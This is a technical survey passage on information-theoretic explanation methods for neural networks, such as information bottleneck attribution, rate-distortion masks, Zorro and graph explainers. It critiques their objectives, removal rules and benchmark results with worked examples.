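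A fixed number of features also gives every input an explanation of the same size, while a tolerance for lost information lets the size vary. L2X, for example, returns ten words whether one "superb" settles the verdict or the verdict depends on a long ironic paragraph. The limits differ again when the label is the exclusive-or of two input bits. A limit of one feature returns a single bit, which is useless without the other. A penalty per feature never returns just one. At a penalty of 0.4 it returns both, for a net score of 0.2, and at 0.6 it returns neither. Any tolerated loss below 1 bit of information returns both.

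### Paying per bit: the information bottleneck

The price per bit comes from the information bottleneck, a principle that Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed in 1999. It introduces a restricted version $Z$ of the input and looks for

$$\max_Z\ I(Y;Z)-\beta\, I(X;Z).$$

In the objective $I(Y;Z) - \beta I(X;Z)$, $\beta$ sets how heavily information about the input is penalized relative to information about the output. Since $Z$ depends on the output only through $X$, $I(Y;Z)$ cannot exceed $I(X;Z)$. Pure noise is therefore an optimal $Z$ when $\beta \geq 1$.

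Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, turned this into an explanation method called IBA (Information Bottleneck Attribution). They leave the trained network unchanged and add noise to a feature map, the grid of numbers (activations) that one of the middle layers passes on. If $R$ is the feature map, the later layers receive

$$Z=\lambda R+(1-\lambda)\,\epsilon,$$

where $\lambda$ is a soft mask with one entry per activation, and $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as that activation has over the data. At $\lambda=1$ the activation passes unchanged, and at $\lambda=0$ the later layers get only noise.

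Computing $I(R;Z)$ exactly requires the distribution of $Z$ over all inputs, which nobody can calculate. Schulz and colleagues substitute a Gaussian $Q$ with the activation's usual mean and variance, and treat the activations as independent. The charge for one activation is then the KL divergence from $Q$ to the distribution of $Z$ given $R$. For an activation that lies $r$ standard deviations from its mean, this works out as

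$$-\log(1-\lambda)+\tfrac12\big[(1-\lambda)^2+\lambda^2r^2-1\big].$$

| $\lambda$ | Average activation ($r=0$) | Unusual activation ($r=2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.46 bits | 1.18 bits |
| 0.9 | 2.61 bits | 4.95 bits |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |

The last row shows why the method needs noise. An exact real number has infinitely many digits, so a hard yes-or-no mask that passes a continuous feature unchanged passes an infinite amount of information. A bottleneck can't assign such a mask a finite penalty.

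Averaged over inputs, the charge is never below $I(R;Z)$, because the excess is a KL divergence from $Q$ to the true distribution of $Z$. Minimising the charge therefore limits the mutual information too. The full loss is the cross-entropy for the target class plus $\beta$ times the total charge. To explain one image, the method starts with $\lambda\approx0.993$ everywhere, so that almost everything passes, and takes ten optimisation steps, each on ten noisy copies, for a total of 100 runs of the network. Alternatively, a second network, trained on the whole training set, predicts $\lambda$. The heatmap adds up the charges at each location. In one example picture, the monkeys' faces get up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree gets almost none.

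They describe this as a guarantee that regions with a score of zero are not necessary for the prediction. The guarantee holds because the formula gives zero only when $\lambda=0$, which means that the later layers received only noise at that location. Checking the output then shows whether the network still predicted the class. The bound alone would not guarantee this for a single image, because it applies to an average over inputs, and the score for one image can fall below the true information in that image's $Z$.

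The guarantee also has two limits. As they note, the network may still use the region when no noise is added. In the review that praises both the acting and the score, the bottleneck can give either phrase a zero, although the network uses both. The zero also applies only to a position in the feature map, not to the pixels under it, because neighbouring activations respond to those pixels too.

The weight $\beta$ on the information term of the loss determines how much of the image the explanation keeps. This term is summed over every activation and is several orders of magnitude larger than the classification loss, so "Restricting the Flow: Information Bottlenecks for Attribution" expresses $\beta$ relative to $k$, the number of activations. In its ResNet-50 example, when $\beta$ is $1000/k$ or more, the method discards everything, the heatmap is uniform, and the probability of the correct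 class drops to 0. At $0.1/k$ the heatmap looks like the one at $1/k$, but more information passes through. The paper chose the method's parameters by searching for the best result on a test that degrades images according to the heatmap, which is also one of its three evaluation metrics. The method beat all ten baselines in five of six settings, but the baselines used the parameters suggested in their original papers.

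With the weight they chose for the information penalty, the network usually predicts the target with a probability close to 1 after optimisation, which they attribute to the removal of negative evidence. Any score based on a single class permits this overshoot, and penalising information encourages it further, because removing evidence against the class improves both terms of the loss.

### From a middle layer to the pixels

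The heatmap has the resolution of the feature map, so Schulz and colleagues stretch it to fit the image. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* that this stretching only makes sense for convolutional networks, whose feature maps keep the layout of the image. In a recurrent network that reads film reviews, IBA gave high scores to all the words. Moving the bottleneck closer to the pixels doesn't help, because a Gaussian fits early layers badly and the information penalty becomes too high. In their example image of a broom next to a trashcan, the broom fades from the heatmap as the bottleneck moves towards the first layer.

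Their method, InputIBA, works in three steps:

1. Run IBA on a deep layer, which gives a noisy feature map $Z^*$ that keeps only predictive information.
2. Find a mask $\lambda_G$ on the input such that the masked input produces the same distribution of deep features as $Z^*$. A generator and a discriminator, trained against each other, do the matching.
3. Use the masked input from step 2 as the reference distribution in place of $Q$, and optimise a second input mask $\Lambda$ with the same kind of loss as before.

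The third step changes what the method penalizes. The formula in Proposition 3 gives a pixel with $\lambda_G=1$ a penalty of 0, whatever its value and whatever $\Lambda$ is. For a pixel with $\lambda_G=0$, the formula matches IBA's. The method therefore penalizes departures from the first mask, but not pixels that the deep layer needs. The reference distribution also contains the pixel values of the image being explained, whereas the true distribution of $Z$ over inputs can't depend on any one input. The formula still works as a penalty, but it no longer estimates how many bits $Z$ carries about the image.

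On ImageNet photographs, InputIBA and IBA did about equally well on a test that inserts the highest-scoring pixels into a blurred image (0.710 and 0.713, higher is better). InputIBA did better on a test that deletes those pixels (0.045 against 0.090, lower is better). Processing one image takes 24 seconds.

### Theorem 5 and its neighbourhood

Both bottleneck methods replace the reward $I(Y;Z)$ with a cross-entropy, which the surrogate bound behind L2X justifies only as a lower bound. Zhang and colleagues try to show that more is true. Their Proposition 4 is an exact identity. With $q(Y|Z)$ for the network's prediction from the noisy input, and both averages running over $Y$ and $Z$, it amounts to

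$$I(Y;Z)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\frac{q(Y|Z)}{p(Y)}\Big]+\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\frac{p(Y|Z)}{q(Y|Z)}\Big].$$

Minimising cross-entropy maximises the first term, and the second term is the gap between the lower bound and the true value. For the cat-and-dog classifier's blank image, that gap is 2.33 bits.

By Theorem 5, the mask that maximises the first term also maximises $I(Y;Z)$ for a local explanation, which has to hold only in a small neighbourhood of the input. The proof requires all points in the neighbourhood to have the same label, and $Z$ to have the same distribution for all of them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to mislead a network, violate the second assumption. If both assumptions hold, the true label has probability 1 given any $Z$, and the best mask makes the network predict that label with probability 1 too, so the gap is zero.

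But under these assumptions, the theorem gives no reason to prefer one mask over another. If every point in the neighbourhood has the same label, then $H(Y)=0$ there, and $I(Y;Z)$ is 0 for every mask, including one that passes only noise. Every mask therefore maximises the mutual information, not just the one with the lowest cross-entropy.

The proof also needs a mask at which the network is certain of the label, and such a mask is not guaranteed to exist. The one-class score can still be interpreted pointwise. If $p(Y)$ denotes the class frequencies over the whole dataset, the first term for a fixed class $c$ is the average of $\log\big(q(c|Z)/p(c)\big)$, the network's estimate of the pointwise mutual information between $Z$ and the class.

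### The bottleneck on graphs

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Information Bottleneck for Subgraph Recognition*, apply the same trade-off to a graph $G$ and its label $Y$:

$$\max_{G_{sub}}\ I(Y;G_{sub})-\beta\, I(G;G_{sub}).$$

They derive this from a version in which $I(G;G_{sub})$ may not exceed a constant. A classification loss replaces the first term. The second is harder to estimate because subgraphs have no obvious reference distribution like the Gaussian $Q$. Yu and colleagues therefore train a network to distinguish a graph paired with its own subgraph from a graph paired with another graph's subgraph. The better any such network can do, the more information the subgraph carries about its graph. A network that misses some of the differences underestimates the information, so the search can lower the penalty by finding subgraphs whose differences the network misses. The penalty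 in IBA overestimates the information on average and doesn't have this weakness.

Penalizing the information an explanation reveals also doesn't always make the explanation smaller. Suppose that every molecule in a dataset contains the same scaffold of 20 atoms plus one of four equally common side groups, and that the side group decides the class. A rule that keeps only the side group reveals 2 bits about the molecule, and so does a rule that keeps both the side group and the scaffold, since the scaffold is the same everywhere. The bottleneck scores both rules equally, but a reader would want the smaller explanation. Yu and colleagues add a separate connectivity loss, which encourages a compact subgraph by pushing neighbouring nodes to be kept or dropped together. They also need this loss because a poor starting point can lead the method to keep every node or none.

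In *MixupExplainer*, Zhang, Luo and Wei (2023) present the graph information bottleneck as the common principle behind GNNExplainer and PGExplainer. They minimise $I(G;G^*)-\alpha I(G^*;Y)$ over the explanation $G^*$, and replace the second term with a cross-entropy in the usual way. An advantage of the information term, in their view, is that it avoids potentially biased constraints, such as a limit on the subgraph's size or connectivity. However, GNNExplainer does constrain the subgraph's size, by penalising the sum of the edge weights.

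How close the two are can be worked out for graphs that share their edges and differ in their node features. Let the reference distribution keep each edge independently with probability $r$. The charge for a mask with edge probabilities $m_e$ is then

$$\sum_e\Big[m_e\log\frac{m_e}{r}+(1-m_e)\log\frac{1-m_e}{1-r}\Big]=\log\frac{1-r}{r}\sum_e m_e-H(M)+\text{const}.$$

For $r=0.1$, the first term is a size penalty of 2.2 nats per edge, and GNNExplainer also has a size penalty. But the mask entropy $H(M)$ has a minus sign, so the bottleneck rewards edges with mask values near 0.5, which reveal less about the graph, whereas GNNExplainer penalises them. GNNExplainer is therefore a special case of the bottleneck only in the loose sense that it trades a prediction loss against some measure of size.

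### Tolerating a fixed loss: rate-distortion explanations

Rate-distortion theory is the part of information theory that deals with lossy compression. It asks how few bits per symbol are enough to reconstruct a signal with an average error (the distortion) below a given level. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, treat an explanation as such a compressed description. They keep the features in $S$, fill the others with random values from a chosen distribution, and measure how far the network's score $\Phi$ moves on average:

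$$D(S)=\mathbb{E}_y\Big[\tfrac12\big(\Phi(x)-\Phi(y)\big)^2\Big],\qquad R(\epsilon)=\min\{|S|:\ D(S)\le\epsilon\}.$$

Here $y$ is the randomly completed input, and $R(\epsilon)$ is the smallest number of features that must be kept for the distortion to stay within the tolerance $\epsilon$. Keeping every feature gives zero distortion, so a solution always exists.

The exclusive-or network outputs 0 for the input $A=1$, $B=1$. If $A$ is kept and $B$ is random, the output is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the distortion is 0.25. Half of this comes from the shift in the average output from 0 to 0.5, and half from the output's variance. Keeping nothing also gives 0.25. The explanation therefore contains both bits if the tolerance is below 0.25 and is empty otherwise. If $B$ were replaced with a fixed value, keeping $A$ alone would give a distortion of 0 or 0.5, depending on that value.

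For networks with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, a subset has distortion $D(S)\le(1-\delta)/2$ exactly when the random completion keeps the original output with probability at least $\delta$. Macdonald and colleagues prove that deciding whether such a subset of a given size exists is complete for NP^PP, a class of problems that researchers assume to be much harder than NP. There are exponentially many subsets to try, and checking each one means counting over all completions. Even approximating the smallest size is hard in the worst case. Returning all $d$ features overshoots it by a factor of at most $d$, and unless P = NP no efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ for any fixed $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Their proof uses artificial logic circuits that a neural network can represent, so the problem may be easier for networks trained on photographs.

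In practice they use a soft mask $s$ and minimise $D(s)+\lambda\|s\|_1$ by gradient descent. This replaces the tolerance with a penalty $\lambda$ per feature, so the user again has to choose a value without knowing in advance how large the distortion will be. They avoid drawing many random completions by passing an approximate mean and variance through the network layer by layer. On two image datasets they report better results than established methods, especially for small explanations.

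Later versions of the framework change the limit again. *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a form that fixes the number of features at $\ell$ and minimises the distortion. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) applies the mask to components of another representation of the input and tests the method on images, audio and simulations of urban environments. The size of an explanation then also depends on the units, because a patch of sky could take thousands of pixels but only a few components that each describe a large area.

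The connection with information theory is looser here than in the bottleneck. The rate in rate-distortion theory is a mutual information, but these methods use the number of features. Their distortion is a squared difference of scores. If it were the KL divergence from the full prediction to the subset conditional, its average over inputs would be $I(X;Y)-I(X_S;Y)$, the information about $Y$ lost by keeping only the subset.

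### Zorro: adding nodes until the prediction holds

*Zorro* (Funke, Khosla and colleagues, 2023) extends the tolerance to graph networks. Its first example has four connected nodes, each with one number between −2 and 3. The network predicts class 1 for the first node if the four numbers add up to at least 0. If the hidden numbers are set to zero, the subset of nodes 1 and 3 keeps the prediction, but so does the empty subset, because its sum is 0. If the hidden numbers can vary, neither subset always keeps the prediction, since a value of −2 at node 4 changes it for the first subset and a value of −1 at node 2 changes it for the empty one.

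Their measure, RDT-Fidelity, is the probability that the network's predicted class stays the same when random values replace everything outside the subset. They also define stability as $1/(1+\mathrm{Var})$, where $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance of the outcome "same class or not". At fidelity $p$ this equals $1/(1+p(1-p))$, so it can't go below 0.8, and it is 1 even for an explanation that never preserves the class. High fidelity implies high stability, but not the other way round, so the method optimises fidelity.

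Zorro starts with an empty explanation. At each step it tries adding a node or node feature from shortlists of ten nodes and ten features, estimates the fidelity of each option with 100 random completions, and keeps the best. It stops when the fidelity reaches a threshold, 0.85 or 0.98 in the experiments. Unlike the search limited to two features, Zorro can recover from a wrong first pick on the exclusive-or by adding elements until it includes both bits, but the explanation may then contain an extra element.

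Funke and colleagues state that the result has at least the threshold fidelity, but only its estimated fidelity is guaranteed to reach the threshold. With a threshold of 0.98, a subset with a true fidelity of 0.95 has about a 12% chance of passing by keeping the class in at least 98 of 100 completions. The search tests many subsets, so it tends to keep those whose estimates are too high by chance. Estimating the chosen subset's fidelity again on new completions would show how much of the original estimate was due to chance.

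Funke and colleagues call earlier methods that maximise mutual information "restrictive" because the objective doesn't require an explanation to be valid (keep the predicted class), sparse or robust to changes in the hidden part. This criticism applies to GNNExplainer. Its entropy objective can favour the wrong class, its soft masks are hard to read, and it tests a subset with only one way of hiding the rest. In tests on three citation networks with four types of graph network, even an empty explanation keeps the predicted class for 11% to 50% of the nodes, about as often as gradient-based explanations do. Zorro, their own method, outperforms the others on fidelity, which it optimises. It also keeps the class more often when the hidden part is filled with zeros, although it doesn't optimise for this.

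The criticism doesn't apply to mutual information itself. If $Y$ is the network's top class and the hidden values are drawn from their distribution given the visible ones, the fidelity of a subset is exactly $p(c|x_S)$, the probability of the original class given the visible values. Its negative logarithm is the one-class score, so a fidelity threshold of 0.85 corresponds to at most 0.234 bits of surprise, and a threshold of 0.98 to at most 0.029. Zorro differs from a mutual-information method in its stopping rule and in drawing each hidden value at random from all the values that feature has in the dataset.

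After finding one explanation, Zorro can set aside the elements it used and look for another among the rest. It often finds several that don't overlap. None of the three limits determines which of several equally good subsets to return.

### Does the penalty find the features the network uses?

Yang, Schmatz and colleagues (2026), in *SMILE*, argue that an information penalty can make this choice. SMILE is a medical classifier that selects its own input features from several kinds of data, such as brain scans and gene measurements, and predicts from the selected ones. Its objective, to be minimised, has both a price on information and a price on size:

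$$-I(Y;\tilde X)+\beta\, I(\tilde X;X)+\lambda\|E\|_0,$$

where $E$ is the mask, $\|E\|_0$ the number of features it keeps, and $\tilde X$ the masked input. With $\beta=0$ this reduces to the objective of INVASE, an earlier method that selects features separately for each input.

The paper's example has four features. The pairs $(x_1,x_2)$ and $(x_3,x_4)$ each separate the two classes, so they have nearly the same mutual information with the class, and they are also the same size. The points are more tightly packed in $(x_3,x_4)$, which gives that pair a lower entropy. For a deterministic mask $I(\tilde X;X)=H(\tilde X)$, so the penalty on $I(\tilde X;X)$ selects $(x_3,x_4)$.

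Yang and colleagues don't test which pair a network relies on, but a discrete version of the example can. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent random numbers from 0 to 3, and let the class be 0 if their sum is even and 1 if it is odd. Let $x_3$ be a fair bit, and let $x_4$ equal $x_3$ for class 0 and the opposite for class 1. Each pair determines the class and no single feature says anything about it. With $\beta=0.1$ the two pairs score as follows (the size term is the same for both):

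| Pair kept | $I(Y;\tilde X)$ | $H(\tilde X)$ | Objective without the size term |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1,x_2)$ | 1 bit | 4 bits | −0.6 |
| $(x_3,x_4)$ | 1 bit | 2 bits | **−0.8** |

Suppose a trained network adds $x_1$ and $x_2$, checks whether the sum is even, and ignores the other two features. The penalty still selects $(x_3,x_4)$, although changing those features never changes the output. It would select the same pair for a network that uses only $(x_3,x_4)$. Both networks give the same answers on the data, and the entropy of the features depends only on the data, so the objective is identical for both.

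The tie-break is even weaker with continuous features, as in the original example. A hard mask passes infinite information for either pair, so only the differential entropies are left to compare, and these depend on the units. Measuring a feature in millimetres instead of metres adds about 10 bits to its differential entropy.

In SMILE, this matters less because the selector and the classifier train together and the classifier sees only the selected features, so the penalty influences what the classifier learns to use. Yang and colleagues justify the penalty partly with a bound on the error on new patients that shrinks as $I(\tilde X;X)$ does. This is a reason to want a compact selection in a new model, but it gives no reason to want one in an existing model. They also fix the number of features for each kind of data, rather than leaving it to the penalties, and choose the smallest number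 before performance drops. The limit therefore amounts to a tolerated loss measured over a whole dataset. For breast cancer subtypes, this gave 30 of 1,000 gene-expression features, along with 30 from each of two other sets of measurements. Random selections of the same kind lowered the accuracy from 87.3% to 70.7%, so the selected features are informative. On brain scans for depression, six of ten training runs selected the same region at the back of the brain.

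Random completion distinguishes the pairs in the discrete example if it draws the hidden features independently of the visible ones. The network uses $x_1$ and $x_2$, so it keeps its answer only half the time when $x_3$ and $x_4$ stay. It always keeps its answer when $x_1$ and $x_2$ stay, and a search like Zorro's would return that pair. But the subset conditional requires drawing the hidden features from their distribution given the visible ones. Because $x_3$ and $x_4$ reveal the class, every completion then has a sum of the right parity, and both pairs have a fidelity of 1.

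## How must features be removed for the information reading to hold?

In the parity example, the result for a subset depended on whether the random completion drew the hidden features independently of the visible ones or conditionally on them. Covert and colleagues work out which of the two the information-theoretic interpretation requires.

*Explaining by Removing* describes every removal method by three choices: how it removes features, which model behaviour it scores while they are missing, and how it turns the scores of many subsets into an explanation. For example, LIME for images fills hidden regions with a default such as grey, scores the prediction for one class, and fits an additive model to the scores. L2X uses a surrogate model, scores the loss against the full prediction, and returns the best subset. The options for each choice can be combined freely, and the paper builds and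 compares more than 60 new combinations.

Once features are removed, the prediction must stay the same whatever values they had. Replacing them with zeros or grey pixels meets this requirement, but blurring doesn't, because a blurred region still depends on the original pixels. A large smooth object such as a mountain stays almost unchanged when blurred. So the blur masks of Fong and Vedaldi don't fully remove the features they hide.

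### One rule for each distribution over inputs

Many rules pass that test, but the laws of probability narrow them down. Let $x_{\bar S}$ be the hidden values and $p(x)$ the distribution of inputs. If the prediction from a subset is to be a genuine conditional probability, then

$$p(y|x_S)=\sum_{x_{\bar S}}p(y,x_{\bar S}|x_S)=\sum_{x_{\bar S}}p(x_{\bar S}|x_S)\,p(y|x_S,x_{\bar S}).$$

The first step adds the probabilities of separate cases, and the second applies the definition of conditional probability. Together they give the subset conditional. Covert and colleagues prove that, for a given network and input distribution, this is the only removal rule that obeys these laws.

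The theorem holds for any distribution over inputs, including unrealistic ones. Replacing hidden features with zeros is consistent with a distribution in which every feature is always zero. The input then never varies, so every subset has zero mutual information with the output and the search cannot rank the subsets. Averaging each hidden feature over its marginal distribution is consistent with a distribution in which all features are independent. The mutual information in the four-line derivation requires the distribution of the real data.

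With conditional removal, each of the six kinds of score in the survey has a probabilistic or information-theoretic meaning. For classifiers with cross-entropy loss, and up to a constant:

| Score of a subset | What it equals | Needs an optimal classifier? |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a chosen class | Conditional probability of the class given $x_S$ | Yes |
| Minus the loss on the true label | Pointwise mutual information of $x_S$ and the label | Yes |
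| Minus the loss averaged over the labels possible for $x$ | Minus the KL divergence from the label's distribution given $x$ to that given $x_S$ | Yes |
| Minus the loss on true labels, averaged over the data | Mutual information of $X_S$ and the label | Yes |
| Minus the loss against the full prediction | Minus the KL divergence from the full prediction to the subset conditional | No |
| The same, averaged over the data | Mutual information of $X_S$ and the network's output | No |

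An optimal classifier outputs the true class probabilities for every input. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that classifiers are rarely optimal, and treat the scores as approximations of the quantities in the upper rows.

The approximation can be poor. Suppose two classes are equally common, and a single yes-or-no feature agrees with the true class 60% of the time. An overconfident network assigns a probability of 0.99 to the class that the feature indicates. The feature carries 0.029 bits about the true class and 0.92 bits about the network's output. The loss on true labels is 1 bit when the feature is hidden and 2.67 bits when it is visible, so the feature scores −1.67 bits, which is the 0.029 bits of information minus a penalty of 1.70 bits for overconfidence.

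The last two rows avoid this problem because they take $Y$ to be a class drawn from the network's own output. Doing the same in the other rows removes the need for an optimal classifier there too.

### What a filler adds to the score

Most methods run the network on a filled-in input instead of computing the subset conditional. Let $q(y|x_S)$ be the network's prediction when a constant replaces the removed features. For a fixed subset, the average cross-entropy against the full prediction is $H(Y|X_S)$ plus the average KL divergence from the subset conditional to $q$. The variational bound behind L2X has the same form, but L2X trains its predictor, which shrinks the KL term. Here the network is fixed, so the size of the KL term depends on how the filler affects the network's output, and it differs from subset to subset.

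Suppose a network predicts pneumonia from a patient's temperature and whether the patient coughs, and the filler is 0 for both. A value of 0 for the cough means "no cough", which is common. A temperature of 0 °C is impossible, and the network might respond to it in any way at all. For one patient with a fever and a cough (scores in bits, lower is better):

| | Only the cough visible | Only the fever visible |
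|---|---|---|
| Subset conditional for pneumonia | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Masked prediction for pneumonia | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| One-class score from the subset conditional | 1.32 | **0.51** |
| One-class score from the masked prediction | **0.15** | 0.62 |
| Entropy of the subset conditional | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| KL term from the filler | 1.08 | 0.01 |
| Average loss over all patients with this value | 2.05 | **0.89** |

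The fever is the better explanation, but a search that uses the masked prediction returns the cough. The cough's score of 0.15 comes almost entirely from the network's reaction to a temperature of 0 °C.

Over all patients who cough, the same reaction makes the cough look worse than it is, since a KL divergence can only add to the average loss. For one input and one class there is no such protection:

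$$-\log q(c|x_S)=-\log p(c|x_S)+\log\frac{p(c|x_S)}{q(c|x_S)},$$

and the last term is negative whenever the filler raises the probability of the class. So a single-input score, unlike an averaged one, can overrate a bad subset. The entropy of the masked prediction is unprotected even on average, as the blank image classified as "cat" showed.

The averaged guarantee also fails with blur, because it assumes that $q$ depends only on the visible values, and a blurred region still reveals something about the hidden ones. If a network still recognises mountains in fully blurred photographs, its loss with nothing visible can be far below $H(Y)$, which is impossible for a prediction that uses only the visible values. The subset then gets credit for information that came through the blur.

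### Approximating the subset conditional

If the data have few features with few values each, one can compute the subset conditional by averaging the network's predictions over the rows that share the visible values. With many features, or continuous ones, hardly any rows match. Covert and colleagues review several substitutes, each exact under its own condition.

The substitute that takes the least computation assumes that the features are independent, so the hidden values can come from any randomly chosen row. This method is known as marginal removal. If the network is also linear, its average output equals its output at the average input, so a single run with every hidden feature set to its mean is enough. This is the best theoretical justification for constant fillers, but few people need to explain a linear network with independent inputs.

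A generative model can learn to sample the hidden features given the visible ones, as image-inpainting models do. FIDO-CA fills hidden image regions this way. If the generator is perfect, its completions follow the true conditional distribution, and the average prediction over many completions approaches the subset conditional.

Predictions have to be averaged over completions before taking the entropy or the logarithm, so a single completion isn't enough, even from a perfect generator. For the exclusive-or, the prediction for each completion has an entropy of 0, but the averaged prediction has an entropy of 1 bit. If a method computes the entropy for each completion and then averages, the result over the whole dataset is $H(Y|X)$ for every fixed subset, because each completed input is another draw from the data. The method then can't rank fixed subsets.

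A surrogate model learns to match the full prediction $p(y|x)$ from inputs with randomly chosen features hidden, so it doesn't need to generate replacement values for them. Training minimises the average loss over inputs and subsets. With cross-entropy loss, the best possible surrogate outputs the subset conditional exactly. This is guaranteed only if the subset is chosen independently of the input, a condition L2X violates because its selector uses the input to choose features.

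Training the original network with some features hidden gives a similar guarantee without a second model, provided the choice of hidden features is again independent of the data. The network learns the label's distribution given any visible subset of features, and learns to treat zeros as missing features. But this method requires training a new classifier, so it doesn't help explain an existing one.

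Covert and colleagues expect that training a separate model for each subset of features gives the closest approximation, since each model has a simple task. This requires 1,024 models for ten features and over a billion for thirty. The predictions also come from models other than the one being explained.

All these guarantees assume perfect training. An imperfect surrogate or generator has its own KL gap, so it replaces one source of error with another. However, a surrogate's error can be measured relative to another surrogate's. When two surrogates are tested on held-out inputs with random features hidden, the one with the lower cross-entropy against the full predictions is on average closer to the subset conditional, because the entropy term is the same for both.

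### Putting subgraphs back among ordinary graphs

Graph networks need no filler for removed parts because they can run on any subgraph, but a small subgraph can still be very unlike the training graphs, even when it is the correct explanation. In the mutagenicity data, the NO₂ group that marks many harmful molecules has only two edges. In the MixupExplainer paper, Zhang and colleagues compared the network's internal representation of whole graphs with its representation of the correct explanations alone. The average cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.57 on BA-Shapes and 0.78 on the mutagenicity data.

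To explain graph $a$, MixupExplainer picks another graph $b$ at random, removes $b$'s own explanation, and joins the rest to the candidate explanation of $a$ with a few random edges. It then searches for the explanation that minimises the cross-entropy between the original label and the network's prediction on the mixed graph.

The justification starts from the fact that if the added part $G^\Delta$ carries no information about the label beyond what the explanation $G^*$ provides, then $H(Y|G^*)=H(Y|G^*,G^\Delta)$ exactly. A part drawn without regard to the label satisfies this condition. But the identity concerns the true conditional entropies and doesn't show that the network's prediction on the mixed graph is close to the subset conditional. For that, Zhang and colleagues prove that mixed graphs follow the same distribution as the original graphs, assuming that the explanation and the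 rest of a graph are independent. Under that assumption, the method is marginal removal for graphs, with the hidden part replaced by one from another example.

The proof also assumes that the explainer has already found the right explanation in both graphs, which is not true early in the search. If the explainer misses a five-node ring in graph $b$, the mixed graph contains both $a$'s house-shaped motif and $b$'s ring, which indicate different classes.

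On the six datasets used for PGExplainer, mixing raised the AUC of GNNExplainer by 0.6% to 32% and that of PGExplainer by 0 to 35.5%. The largest gain was on BA-2motifs, where PGExplainer went from 0.679 to 0.920, but Luo and colleagues had reported 0.926 there without mixing. On Tree-Grid, GNNExplainer rose from 0.379 to 0.501, which is no better than guessing, while its AUC in the earlier comparison was 0.875. The networks and settings differ between the papers, so part of the gain may come from weak baselines.

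Zhang and colleagues also report that AUC improved most on the datasets where mixing brought the representations closer to those of whole graphs. BA-Shapes is an exception in their results, with the biggest rise in cosine similarity, from 0.57 to 0.94, but almost no gain in AUC.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, object to the independence assumption. In real molecules, which scaffold occurs can depend on which groups are attached to it. Their method, ProxyExplainer, trains a generator to produce a "proxy graph" that contains the explanation and resembles the training graphs. With $G'$ for the candidate explanation, $\tilde G$ for a proxy graph and $Q$ for the generator, the prediction from the subgraph becomes

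$$P(Y|G')=\mathbb{E}_{\tilde G\sim Q(\tilde G|G')}\big[P(Y|\tilde G)\big].$$

If $Q$ were the true distribution of whole graphs given the subgraph, this would be exactly the subset conditional. The paper instead requires $Q(\tilde G|G')$ to be close to the distribution of all training graphs. Applied to every $G'$, this requirement would make the proxy independent of the explanation, so it makes sense only for the average of $Q(\tilde G|G')$ over explanations.

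The generator's design is a bigger departure. One part reconstructs the explanation. The other encodes the rest of the same graph with some noise and decodes a perturbed version, and the training loss rewards proxies that resemble the original graph. The proxy therefore depends on the edges that the explanation leaves out, just as a blurred image depends on the hidden pixels. If the noise is weak, the network may predict the right class from information outside the explanation. Chen and colleagues rely on the remainder being irrelevant to the label, but that is true only once the explanation is good.

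In practice, ProxyExplainer found the known explanations better than its competitors did. The AUCs are averages over ten runs with a three-layer graph network:

| Dataset | PGExplainer | MixupExplainer | ProxyExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 0.832 | 0.863 | 0.977 |
| Benzene | 0.793 | 0.611 | 0.845 |
| Alkane-Carbonyl | 0.660 | 0.811 | 0.934 |
| Fluoride-Carbonyl | 0.702 | 0.706 | 0.758 |
| BA-2motifs | 0.734 | 0.906 | 0.935 |
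| BA-3motifs | 0.796 | 0.859 | 0.960 |

On Benzene, mixing does much worse than plain PGExplainer, which fits the objection that the parts of real molecules aren't independent. Chen and colleagues also measured how far each kind of graph is from the training graphs by comparing distributions of graph statistics such as the number of edges per node. On MUTAG the total distance was 1.03 for the correct explanations, 0.81 for PGExplainer's and 0.32 for the proxy graphs. The proxies are much closer to real molecules, but a copy of the original molecule would be closer still, so the distance can't show how much a proxy reveals about the original.

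### Recalibrating the network on masked inputs

A different repair leaves the filler alone and corrects the network's confidence. A classifier is calibrated if, among the inputs to which it gives a class a probability of 0.7, 70% belong to that class. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, ask what happens to an explanation when the network is poorly calibrated on masked inputs. Here $Y$ is the true label, $f_S$ the masked prediction from a subset and $f_\emptyset$ the prediction with everything hidden. They score a subset by how much it lowers the average cross-entropy compared with hiding everything, and show that this score equals

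$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(Y)\,\|\,f_\emptyset\big)+I(f_S;Y)-\mathrm{CE}(f_S).$$

In this formula $\mathrm{CE}(f_S)$ is the calibration error, not the cross-entropy. It is the average KL divergence from the true label frequencies to the masked prediction, with the frequencies taken among inputs that share that prediction. The first term is a bias from the filler and is the same for every subset. This bias is 2.33 bits for the network that predicts "cat" on a blank image, though no subset can carry more than 1 bit about two balanced classes.

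If the network is calibrated on every kind of masked input, the outer terms vanish and the score is exactly $I(f_S;Y)$. This is the information in the network's masked prediction, which is at most the information in the features. For a constant filler, the KL gap from the filler splits accordingly, with the label in place of the network's output:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(Y|X_S)\,\|\,f_S\big)\big]=\big[I(X_S;Y)-I(f_S;Y)\big]+\mathrm{CE}(f_S).$$

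Recalibration can remove only the last term. Suppose a network gives the same output for every image that is mostly grey. Recalibration can turn that output into the class frequencies, but a small patch showing a dog's face will still score zero, because the output doesn't depend on the patch.

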